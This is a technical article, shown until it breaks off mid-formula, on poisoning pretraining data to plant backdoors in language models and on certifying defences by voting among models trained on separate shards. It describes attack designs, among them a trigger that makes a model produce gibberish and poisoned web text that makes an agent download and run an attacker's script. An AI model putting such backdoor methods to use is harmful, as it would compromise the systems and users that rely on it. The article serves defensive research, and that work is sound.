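# Language models trained on separate data as a basis for poisoning certificates

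## Poisoned training data and what a certificate promises

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Pretraining, its longest training stage, uses billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

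Anyone can publish text on the web that may end up in a pretraining corpus. Poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers would have to use the trigger by chance.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

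Researchers used to measure a pretraining attack by the share of the corpus it required. The figure in a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues was 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of poison, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. By this measure, large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more text and the attacker needs proportionally more poisoned documents.

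Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The team also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. This gave 24 combinations, each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

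The attack was meant to teach a model to write normally until a trigger appeared, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The team scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The team measured the perplexity of the models' own continuations of 300 held-out prompts, with and without the trigger. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent text, and a gap above 50 was enough to indicate visibly broken output.

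With 250 documents, the gap exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents. In the curves Anthropic published, its gap opened last and reached only about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

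The team also ran smaller experiments with different attack goals. They resumed pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They then used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a curve fitted to those runs, the required number grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is presumably why it is called "near-constant" rather than constant. The team warns that the fitted formula depends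 heavily on the operations they allowed in it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model drop its refusals, write insecure code or take harmful actions as an agent. Refusals are hard to test right after pretraining because the model completes harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks such text shows up only after post-training has taught the model to refuse. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. When they imitated post-training by tuning the German-switching Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

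### Where the constant number breaks down

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of those gaps. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, post-trained each on clean data to act as an agent that issues terminal commands, and tested whether a trigger would make the agent try to download and run an attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered all three sizes and two kinds of trigger. With 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, so differences at this level are probably noise between single runs.

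The results change when poison makes up 0.1% of the corpus, about half a million documents. The more effective trigger, an ordinary file path containing a company's name, worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so size alone made the attack stronger. The amount of poison a backdoor needs therefore depends a great deal on what the attacker wants it to do. These runs cannot show whether the harder behaviour or the clean post-training raised that amount here, because both changed together.

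Evidence from fine-tuning is mixed on whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number, not the share, determined whether a model learned a hidden malicious action, though nothing worked below 750 examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the share mattered instead for another attack: 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones were as potent as 4,000 among 6,000. Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned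 Michael. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Dilution does reduce other kinds of harm. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models trained on the larger corpus memorized the same text less well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage, measured as the rise in perplexity on clean text, grows as a power of the poisoned share. Backdoors may differ because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response.

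*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial theory. It gives an exact solution for a model with a single artificial neuron, showing how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class of examples. If the model cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The poisoned fraction still matters in that case, but much less. However, a single neuron is much simpler than a language model.

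A prudent defender would plan against a number of poisoned documents and not rely on the size of the corpus for protection. A few hundred are enough for an attacker's simplest goals, and harder ones seem to need thousands or far more. Attackers could probably insert enough documents. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

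### Defences with and without a proof

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them comes from testing them against a set of attacks. Some filter inputs for improbable tokens that could be triggers. Others retrain the model on clean examples, prune suspicious neurons, or train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The test results are useful, but they don't guarantee that a defence will stop attacks that weren't tested.

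Clean post-training does not reliably remove backdoors. It nearly removed the German-switching backdoor in the small test by Souly and colleagues, where the tuning data trained directly against the backdoored behaviour. But the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which was trained in with far more poison, still worked on more than nine prompts in ten. Filters can also fail. The strongest poison in the agent study is ordinary prose, such as a note in a software project's history, stating that a certain path calls for a certain command. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens and made models learn secret responses that appear nowhere in the training text, so a filter that searches the corpus for those responses cannot find them.

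A certificate is a proof that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given output or produce a given harmful one. Unlike a test result, the proof covers every dataset the attacker could create within the budget, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Research on proving limits on poisoning predates today's language models. In 2017, for instance, Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the damage from a corrupted fraction of the data.

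Let D be the clean dataset and D′ the poisoned one. Their symmetric difference, D △ D′, is the set of documents that belong to exactly one of the two. The attacker's budget limits the size of this set. Suppose D contains three documents, A, B and C.

- If the attacker adds a document X, the datasets differ in X alone, and the cost is 1.
- If the attacker deletes C, the cost is again 1.
- If the attacker rewrites B as B*, the cost is 2, because B has gone and B* is new.

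Let f_D(x) be the answer to an input x from the model that a fixed training procedure produces from D. The answer is certified at k if f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ k. The radius is the largest k for which this can be proved. A radius of 250 would cover the insertion of 250 documents, and so the whole gibberish attack, but only 125 rewrites.

In practice the defender has the possibly poisoned dataset D′ and never sees the clean dataset D. The certificate still applies because the symmetric difference is the same in both directions. If the defender trains on D′ and certifies an answer at radius k, and the attacker changed at most k documents, then D is within the certified range, and a model trained on it would have given the same answer.

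A certificate covers only one answer to one input, and another input may have a smaller radius or none. The certified answer can still be wrong, since a model can make mistakes even when trained on clean data. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds the budget. Its strength also depends on the unit of poisoning, which is whatever the budget counts, whether documents, websites or whole data sources. Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a corpus could make the page longer. A budget in documents already allows for that, because a document of any length counts as one. It gives much less protection against someone who owns a website with 10,000 pages, and the website is the better unit for that threat.

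There are far too many possible D′ to establish a certificate by retraining on each one, so the proof has to come from the way training works. Ordinary pretraining makes such a proof difficult because one model learns from all the documents, and each document can affect every parameter. The best-known remedy is to split the data, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote, so that one inserted document can corrupt at most one vote.

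A shard is one of several disjoint parts of the training data. An expert is a model, or part of a model, trained on a single shard or domain. A seed model is a model trained on shared data. Developers start each expert as a copy of the seed model, then train the experts separately.

Developers already train some language models in separate parts for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Branch-train-merge makes parallel training more efficient, sharded training makes data easier to delete later, and FlexOlmo lets data owners withdraw their contributions. Could the parts of such a model vote, and would the vote provide a guarantee against poisoning at the scale of pretraining?

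## How a vote among separately trained models gives a guarantee

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) showed how to turn a vote into a certificate against any mix of inserted, deleted and altered training data. They worked with image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Their method has three steps.

1. Run every training item through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns an item into a number. Divide that number by S, the number of shards, and use the remainder to choose the item's shard.
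2. Train one model on each shard.
3. Give a new input to all S models and return the label with the most votes.

For images, Levine and Feizi assigned each image to a shard by adding up its pixel values. Almost any formula works if its result depends only on the item itself. If a developer instead assigned documents to shards in rotation, an attacker who inserted one document at the front would push every later document into the next shard, and all S models would change. With a hash function, the other documents stay in their original shards.

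### One changed item, at most one changed vote

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Inserting or deleting one document changes one shard, so it changes at most one model. The proof assumes nothing about how badly that model goes wrong. In the worst case its vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers n₁ by one and raises n₂ by one. Each poisoned document therefore narrows the gap by at most 2. After k of them the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2k, so the winner keeps its lead whenever

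n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The radius is the largest k that satisfies this inequality. (If a fixed rule settles ties in the winner's favour, a gap of 2k is enough.)

If nine models vote 7 to 2, the gap is 5, which equals 2 × 2 + 1, so the radius is 2. Two poisoned documents can bring the vote to 5 to 4 at worst, and a third could make it 4 to 5. A rewritten document can change two votes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may go into another.

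An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which shard each poisoned document lands in. The certificate already covers this, because it is computed for the worst case, in which every poisoned document lands in a different shard whose model had voted for the winner.

The gap is at most S, its value when the vote is unanimous. So 2k + 1 ≤ S, and k can be at most (S − 1)/2. Nine models can certify an answer against at most four changes, because an attacker who controls five of them can outvote the rest. To cover the 250 documents of the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, a defender would need at least 501 models in complete agreement. If 70% of the models chose the winner and the other 30% chose the runner-up, the gap would be 0.4 × S, and the defender would need about 1,250 models.

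### Four premises

The proof is short, but a useful certificate depends on four premises.

1. Each training item reaches one model only.
2. Training is isolated and reproducible, so a model whose shard has not changed comes out exactly the same.
3. Enough of the models can answer the question correctly alone.
4. Each model casts a discrete vote, and a fixed rule combines the votes.

Ordinary ensembles don't meet the requirement that each training item reach only one model. Statisticians have long trained groups of models on overlapping random samples to improve accuracy, and a common recommendation is to put half the data in each sample. One poisoned item would then reach about half the models.

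Isolation is easy to break by accident. Levine and Feizi built on image-classification code that rescaled its inputs with constants computed from the whole training set. This would have let every image slightly influence every model, so they recomputed the constants for each shard. Training also normally depends on random numbers and on the order of the data, so they fixed the random seed and sorted each shard. Otherwise a model could change its vote between two runs on identical data, which would break the proof's requirement that models with unchanged shards keep the same votes.

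The models may share a starting point if the attacker cannot influence it. Levine and Feizi used this in a second method, which defends against attackers who can change only the labels of images. They gave all the models the same features, learned from the unlabelled images, and split only the labels among them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 250 models reached 90.33% accuracy, against 55.65% when each had to learn everything from its own shard. Language models could benefit similarly from a shared seed model, but the certificate would not cover poison in the seed model's training data.

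The proof is valid without redundancy, the ability of many models to answer correctly alone, but it then certifies very little. If only one of nine models can answer a medical question correctly, the other eight will outvote it or split their votes among different answers, and the result will be wrong or have a tiny radius.

Voting limits each model's influence on the result to one vote. If the models' parameters were averaged instead, a corrupted model could move the average by any amount. Levine and Feizi thought it would be hard to derive a guarantee for averaged parameters, because a deep network's output depends on them in a highly non-linear way. Image labels can be counted directly as votes, but two models seldom write the same paragraph, so the method has to be extended for generated text.

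### Poisoned ensembles and triggers

A certificate still holds when the developer has trained on poisoned data. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) proves a version that also allows for tampering with the input.

A successful attack can produce a wide margin. Suppose clean models would have voted 5 to 4 for answer A, and an attacker poisons three of the five that chose it. Answer B now wins 7 to 2, with a radius of 2. The certificate is correct, because it covers two changes and the attacker made three. A wide margin is therefore not evidence that the data are clean, and the developer still has to decide how many poisoned documents are plausible.

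To stop a backdoor, a certificate has to cover the input that contains the trigger, because it compares clean and poisoned training on the same input. Suppose the answer to a prompt containing the SUDO trigger has a radius of 250. If the attacker inserted no more than 250 documents, the models answer as they would have after clean training. Nothing in clean training would teach a model to respond to SUDO with gibberish, so the backdoor fails. A certificate for the same prompt without the trigger would not help, because backdoored models behave normally on that prompt.

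Some triggers would mislead a clean model too. For example, an attacker can often make an image classifier fail by altering a few pixels, without touching the training data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore limit the claim that voting stops backdoors to triggers that do not work on models trained without poison. The triggers in the language-model experiments described earlier, such as an odd word or a file path, probably meet this condition, but jailbreaks do not, because they are prompts that get even a clean model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

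PECAN covers the remaining case by also trying to prove, for each model, that no permitted change to the input could alter the model's answer. If the proof fails, the model abstains, and the calculation treats the abstention as a vote the attacker controls. Let N₁ be the number of proven votes for the winner, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. If ties go against the winner, the radius is (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − 1)/2, rounded down. If one of the seven majority models in the 7–2 vote abstains, the radius falls from 2 to (6 − 2 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1.

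Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on a malware detector trained on 600,000 files. The attack poisoned 0.1% of them and altered up to three of the 2,351 features of each malicious file at test time. It got 67% of the malware past an undefended detector. Against a plain vote among models trained on 3,000 separate shards, it still succeeded on 33.91%, even though that defence gave only answers it could certify against that much poison. The certificate implies that models trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes on those files. PECAN cut the attack's success rate to 2.19%, but it declined to answer on 56% of unaltered files.

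This kind of protection also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues reported that one of the stronger methods for proving that an input is safe took 42 minutes on a single small image with 100 networks. That is far too slow for an ensemble of large language models, at least with the methods they had.

### Getting a larger radius from the same data

The plain bound pessimistically assumes that every poisoned item turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) count the damage more carefully in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They cut the data into S × d small buckets, train S × d models and give each bucket to d of them. Each model still trains on 1/S of the data, and a poisoned item still reaches 1/S of the models, but the defender now knows which d models share each bucket and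 how they voted. If some of them had already voted against the winner, poisoning their bucket can reduce the winner's lead by less.

Suppose six ordinary shards produce three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "fox" and "horse". One poisoned image can create a 2–2 tie between cat and dog, so the radius is 0. With d = 2 there are twelve models, which we can arrange in a ring so that each bucket feeds two neighbours. Suppose the votes double to 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the models voting for cat alternate with the others. A poisoned image can then switch at most one cat vote and one fox or horse vote to dog. Cat still leads by 5 to 4, so the radius is 1. The improvement depends on the arrangement, because if two cat models were neighbours, poisoning the bucket that feeds both could produce a 4–4 tie.

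In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB (German traffic signs). The method requires training d times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) presents an improvement that needs less computation. A neural network gives every label a score, but a plain vote uses only each model's top choice. The paper's method has two rounds. The first is the usual vote, which selects the two leading labels. In the second, each model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher, so models whose top choice was eliminated still affect the result.

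Suppose nine models cast four votes for cat, three for dog, one for fox and one for horse. The models that voted for fox and horse both rank cat above dog. The table shows what happens as an attacker switches models' votes from cat to dog.

| Poisoned images | First round | Plain winner | Run-off | Run-off winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat 4, dog 3, fox 1, horse 1 | cat | cat 6, dog 3 | cat |
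| 1 | cat 3, dog 4, fox 1, horse 1 | dog | cat 5, dog 4 | cat |
| 2 | cat 2, dog 5, fox 1, horse 1 | dog | cat 4, dog 5 | dog |

The plain vote has a radius of 0, since one poisoned image is enough to change its winner. To prove that the run-off has a radius of 1, the defender has to rule out two other attacks. First, the attacker might knock cat out in the first round by lifting two rivals above it. That takes more than one image, because fox and horse both start three votes behind cat. Second, the attacker might lift fox past dog into the run-off and have it beat cat there. If all the other models prefer cat to fox, fox would start the run-off behind by 8 to 1, and the same goes for horse. The smallest successful attack therefore needs two images, so the radius is 1.

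Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many poisoned samples each kind of attack would need and take the smallest number. The certified radius is one less than that. The run-off needs no extra training, and it raised certified accuracy over the plain vote by up to 3 to 5 points, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training for the run-off took about 3 hours, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation at d = 16, and the run-off certified more images against large attacks.

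Language models score every possible next token, so a vote among them can also include a run-off. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split a set of human preference data into 20 shards and tuned a copy of a small language model on each. They measured the share of prompts for which they could prove that nine poisoned examples would not change the first token of the answer. The run-off raised that share from 46% to 62% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 23% to 54% for one with 4 billion.

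Neither refinement raises the ceiling of about S/2. They help when the models disagree, and a unanimous vote gains nothing from either.

### The price in accuracy

Adding shards raises the maximum number of changes the vote can certify against, but leaves each model with less data. On an easy task, the vote can make up for weak models. Levine and Feizi divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among 1,200 models, about 50 images each. The models averaged 77% accuracy on the test digits, but their vote was 95.85% accurate and certified correct answers for half of the test images against 448 changes. With 3,000 models, the number of changes rose to 509, but the vote's accuracy fell to 93.36%.

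On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, using more shards made the certificates worse. Going from 50 models to 250 lowered the vote's accuracy from 70.16% to 55.65% and the median radius from 9 to 5, even though the largest possible radius rose fivefold. The models had become too weak to agree by a wide margin. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks* reports a similar problem for networks that learn from connected data, such as citations between papers.

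*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that when simple partitioning split the connections into more than about 30 shards, the vote was less accurate than a plain network that ignored the connections.

In 2023 Wang and Feizi ran what was then the largest test of the method. They used ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To save computation, they made each network narrower as the number of shards grew. The last column gives the time needed to classify 50,000 images.

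| Shards | Accuracy | Largest possible radius | Total training time | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 0 | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.92% | 1 | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 32.06% | 1 | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3 | 3.0 hours | 47 seconds |
| 9 | 23.57% | 4 | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 18.29% | 7 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

With sixteen shards, accuracy fell by about two thirds, and the vote could certify at most seven changes. Wang and Feizi trained a network of the narrower width used for four shards on all the data, and it still reached 50.72%, so most of the drop to 32.06% must come from splitting the data. Accuracy fell less on an easier task. When an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy went from 97.03% to 83.17% at 16 shards.

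Wang and Feizi concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, the number of shards a dataset can support is its size divided by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If one model needs 100,000 examples, a million examples will support about ten shards. More data-efficient learners would allow more shards. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture, an unproved claim about the limits of any defence, is true, voting with the most data-efficient learners is close to the best possible defence.

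In practice the vote can resist far more poison than it can certify against, because one poisoned item seldom corrupts a whole model. Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 ImageNet images with a one-pixel trigger. The backdoor worked 67% of the time on a single model and 0.35% of the time on the 16-shard ensemble. The ensemble was much less effective against a more conspicuous trigger, a black square 16 pixels wide. With only 128 poisoned images, that backdoor worked 95% of the time on the single model and 83.5% of the time on the ensemble.

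Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor a model, which suggests that language models might benefit in the same way. If each model needs about 250 of these documents, an attacker would have to get that many into each of several shards. But this is a guess based on known attacks, and a certificate has to hold for unknown ones too. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) narrows this gap by calculating the worst case from the trained networks' internals, but only for attackers who change labels.

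Other certificates come from analysing the training of a single model directly, without a vote, as in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). The paper criticises voting because up to thousands of models must be trained, stored and run, but acknowledges that voting works on larger models than its own method can handle.

Experiments have grown much larger since the ImageNet study. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 shards.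 Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough processors running in parallel could reduce it again. All 500 copies began as the same pretrained model, so the certificate covers the 50,000 fine-tuning examples but not the pretraining data.

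## Three designs that train on separate data

Branch-train-merge and FlexOlmo split the data during pretraining, earlier than the tool-use ensemble did, and SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) can split it from the first step. None of the three was designed to resist poisoning, so they meet some premises of a certified vote by accident and miss others.

### Branch-train-merge

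Large language models usually train on hundreds or thousands of processors at once. At every step the processors exchange results to keep their copies of the model identical, which slows training and occupies a whole cluster. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this communication by training separate models on separate parts of the corpus.

1. Seed: train one model on a mixed corpus.
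2. Branch: copy the seed model once for each domain.
3. Train: continue training each copy on its own domain, with no exchange between copies.
4. Merge: add the finished experts to the collection.

A domain here is a source of documents, such as US court opinions or Reddit. Despite its name, the last step keeps the experts as separate models, though the team also tried averaging their parameters into one model. The main experiments used eight domains and experts of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the seed phase took half the training steps. An ordinary model of the largest size needed 128 processors working in sync, while each expert of that size needed 16 and trained about 33% faster.

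To predict the next token, the system runs every expert and takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

p(token | context) = Σⱼ p(token | context, domain j) × p(domain j | context)

The first factor is expert j's own prediction. The second is the domain posterior, the probability that the text belongs to domain j given what has appeared so far. It comes from Bayes' rule:

p(domain j | context) = p(context | domain j) × p(domain j) / Σᵢ p(context | domain i) × p(domain i)

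Here p(context | domain j) is the probability that expert j gave to the text so far, so an expert that predicted the earlier words well gets more weight. The prior, p(domain j), comes from 100 sequences of sample text and then stays fixed.

Suppose there are three experts, for law, medicine and code, with equal priors. If they gave the text so far probabilities in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1, their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If they now give the word "plaintiff" probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.03, the system's probability is 0.4 + 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.405, nearly all of it from the law expert. Li and colleagues found that the weights concentrated on a few experts even when many were available.

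This is very different from a vote in which each model counts once. Bayes' rule could even give a poisoned expert more weight on exactly the prompts that contain the trigger, because an expert trained on many examples of a trigger will tend to predict it better than the others do.

*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to find domains, because web crawls seldom record which domain a document belongs to. Its variant, c-BTM, first turns each document into a list of numbers based on its words, with less weight on words that are common across documents. The k-means algorithm then places k centres among the documents. It assigns each document to a nearby centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats. The team placed the centres using 384,000 web documents and kept the clusters equal in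 size during this step, because lopsided clusters produced worse experts. They then assigned every document in the corpus to its nearest centre and trained one expert on each cluster, starting from the pretrained model OPT.

When c-BTM generates text, the weight of each expert depends on the distance dⱼ between the current context and the centre of the expert's cluster:

weight of expert j ∝ exp(−dⱼ² / T)

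A lower temperature T concentrates the weight on the nearest experts; the team mostly used 0.1. The system can keep only the largest few weights and rescale them to add up to 1. At T = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give raw weights of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02. Keeping the top two and rescaling gives 0.73 and 0.27. Using two or four experts worked about as well as using all of them. The saving in computation matters because the largest collection had 128 experts of 1.3 billion parameters each.

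A poisoned c-BTM expert cannot raise its weight by predicting a trigger well, because the weights don't depend on the experts' predictions. But the cluster centres come from the corpus, so a document in the sample can shift a centre and move other documents from one expert to another. The hash function in Levine and Feizi's method prevents this.

### SISA

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. This is difficult with neural networks because each training update builds on all the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of one item. The surest way to remove it is to retrain without the item, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) designed SISA, in *Machine Unlearning*, to reduce the computation this takes.

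SISA splits the training data into S shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote, an arrangement that Levine and Feizi later used for certificates. It also divides each shard into R slices. Each model trains on its shard's first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters) before adding each new slice. To delete an item, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved just before adding the item's slice and retrains only that model from there.

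Bourtoule and colleagues measure the cost by the number of items that a model has to train on again. If there are N items in total, one deletion costs about N/S instead of N. Requests that arrive one at a time cost at most about N/S each. A developer might prefer to collect K requests and handle them together. A shard then escapes retraining only if all K requests miss it, which has a probability of (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected cost is

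N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K.

With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on 5% of the data, twenty requests require retraining on 64%, and sixty on 95%. This fits the team's finding that sharding loses its advantage above about three requests per shard.

Slicing saves less retraining. With three slices, the stages of training cover one, two and three slices' worth of data, a total of six units. Deleting an item from the first slice means repeating all six units, while the second slice requires five and the third requires three. The average is 14/3 units, or 78% of the full work. With more slices the average approaches two thirds of the full work, so slicing makes an average deletion at most 1.5 times faster, however many checkpoints the developer stores.

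The team tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deletion became 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, deletion became only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images whose true class was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Pretraining helped a great deal. When the team started with a network trained on ImageNet and split only CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, into ten shards, accuracy fell by about 4 points. SISA could then delete CIFAR-100 images quickly, but not the ImageNet images used to pretrain the network.

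Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a controller to weight each model. The controller improved accuracy modestly, but they decided against using it because it might itself need retraining after a deletion. Language models with a trained router have the same problem.

### SISA at the scale of language models

Recent surveys question whether SISA suits large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods "rarely practical for modern LLMs" because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, describes a dilemma in choosing the number of shards, S. Adding shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that every query has to go through all the models, and that the ensemble performs worse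 as its models grow more different from each other.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, measured how much computation sharding adds to each query. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model, on small sets of reasoning tasks, either as one model or as four models on four shards. Four shards cut the computation for a deletion from about 71 trillion operations to 14 trillion, but each query took four times as much computation. The team proposed dividing the saving per deletion by the extra computation per query, which gives the number of queries at which the saving is used up. On a task about sports, the saving was 57 trillion operations and each query took an extra 20.9 billion, so four shards used less computation overall only if there were fewer than about 2,700 queries for each deletion request. A popular chatbot would pass that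 number very quickly. Redoing pretraining takes vastly more computation than redoing fine-tuning, so the break-even point for deleting pretraining data would be much higher.

Accuracy depends on the task, as it did with images. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 to 200 shards lowered accuracy only from 80.73% to 78.56% on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result, in which deletion was fairly quick but overall accuracy fell. Both results are for classification, where a model chooses among a few labels. Retraining an affected shard of the film reviews took less than a fifth of a second, so the experiment provides little evidence about splitting a corpus of a trillion tokens.

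### FlexOlmo

Hospitals, publishers and companies hold text that could improve a language model but cannot or will not hand it over. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model to which each data owner can contribute an expert without sharing the data. Anyone running the model can later remove that expert.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. In the usual architecture for language models, the transformer, each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks in each layer, and a router selects which ones process each token. Normally all these parts train together on all the data.

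In FlexOlmo, the experts train separately. The developer first trains a public model on public text and gives every data owner a copy. Each owner then builds a small mixture with two experts. One is the public model's feed-forward network, which stays frozen, meaning that training does not change it. The other starts as a copy of that network and trains on the owner's data. The attention layers also stay frozen. Because each new expert trains alongside the same public expert, the new experts work together when combined later, even though they were not trained together. Shi and colleagues found that experts trained without this arrangement diverged too much to combine well.

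The router needs the same treatment. For each expert i it has a row of numbers rᵢ, and it scores the expert by multiplying this row with the token's internal vector x. The owner sets the first values of the row by averaging numerical summaries of some of its documents, then trains the row together with the expert while the public model's row stays frozen. To assemble the final model, the developer collects the experts and stacks their rows into one table. The output of a layer for a token is

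y = Σ wᵢ × Mᵢ(x),

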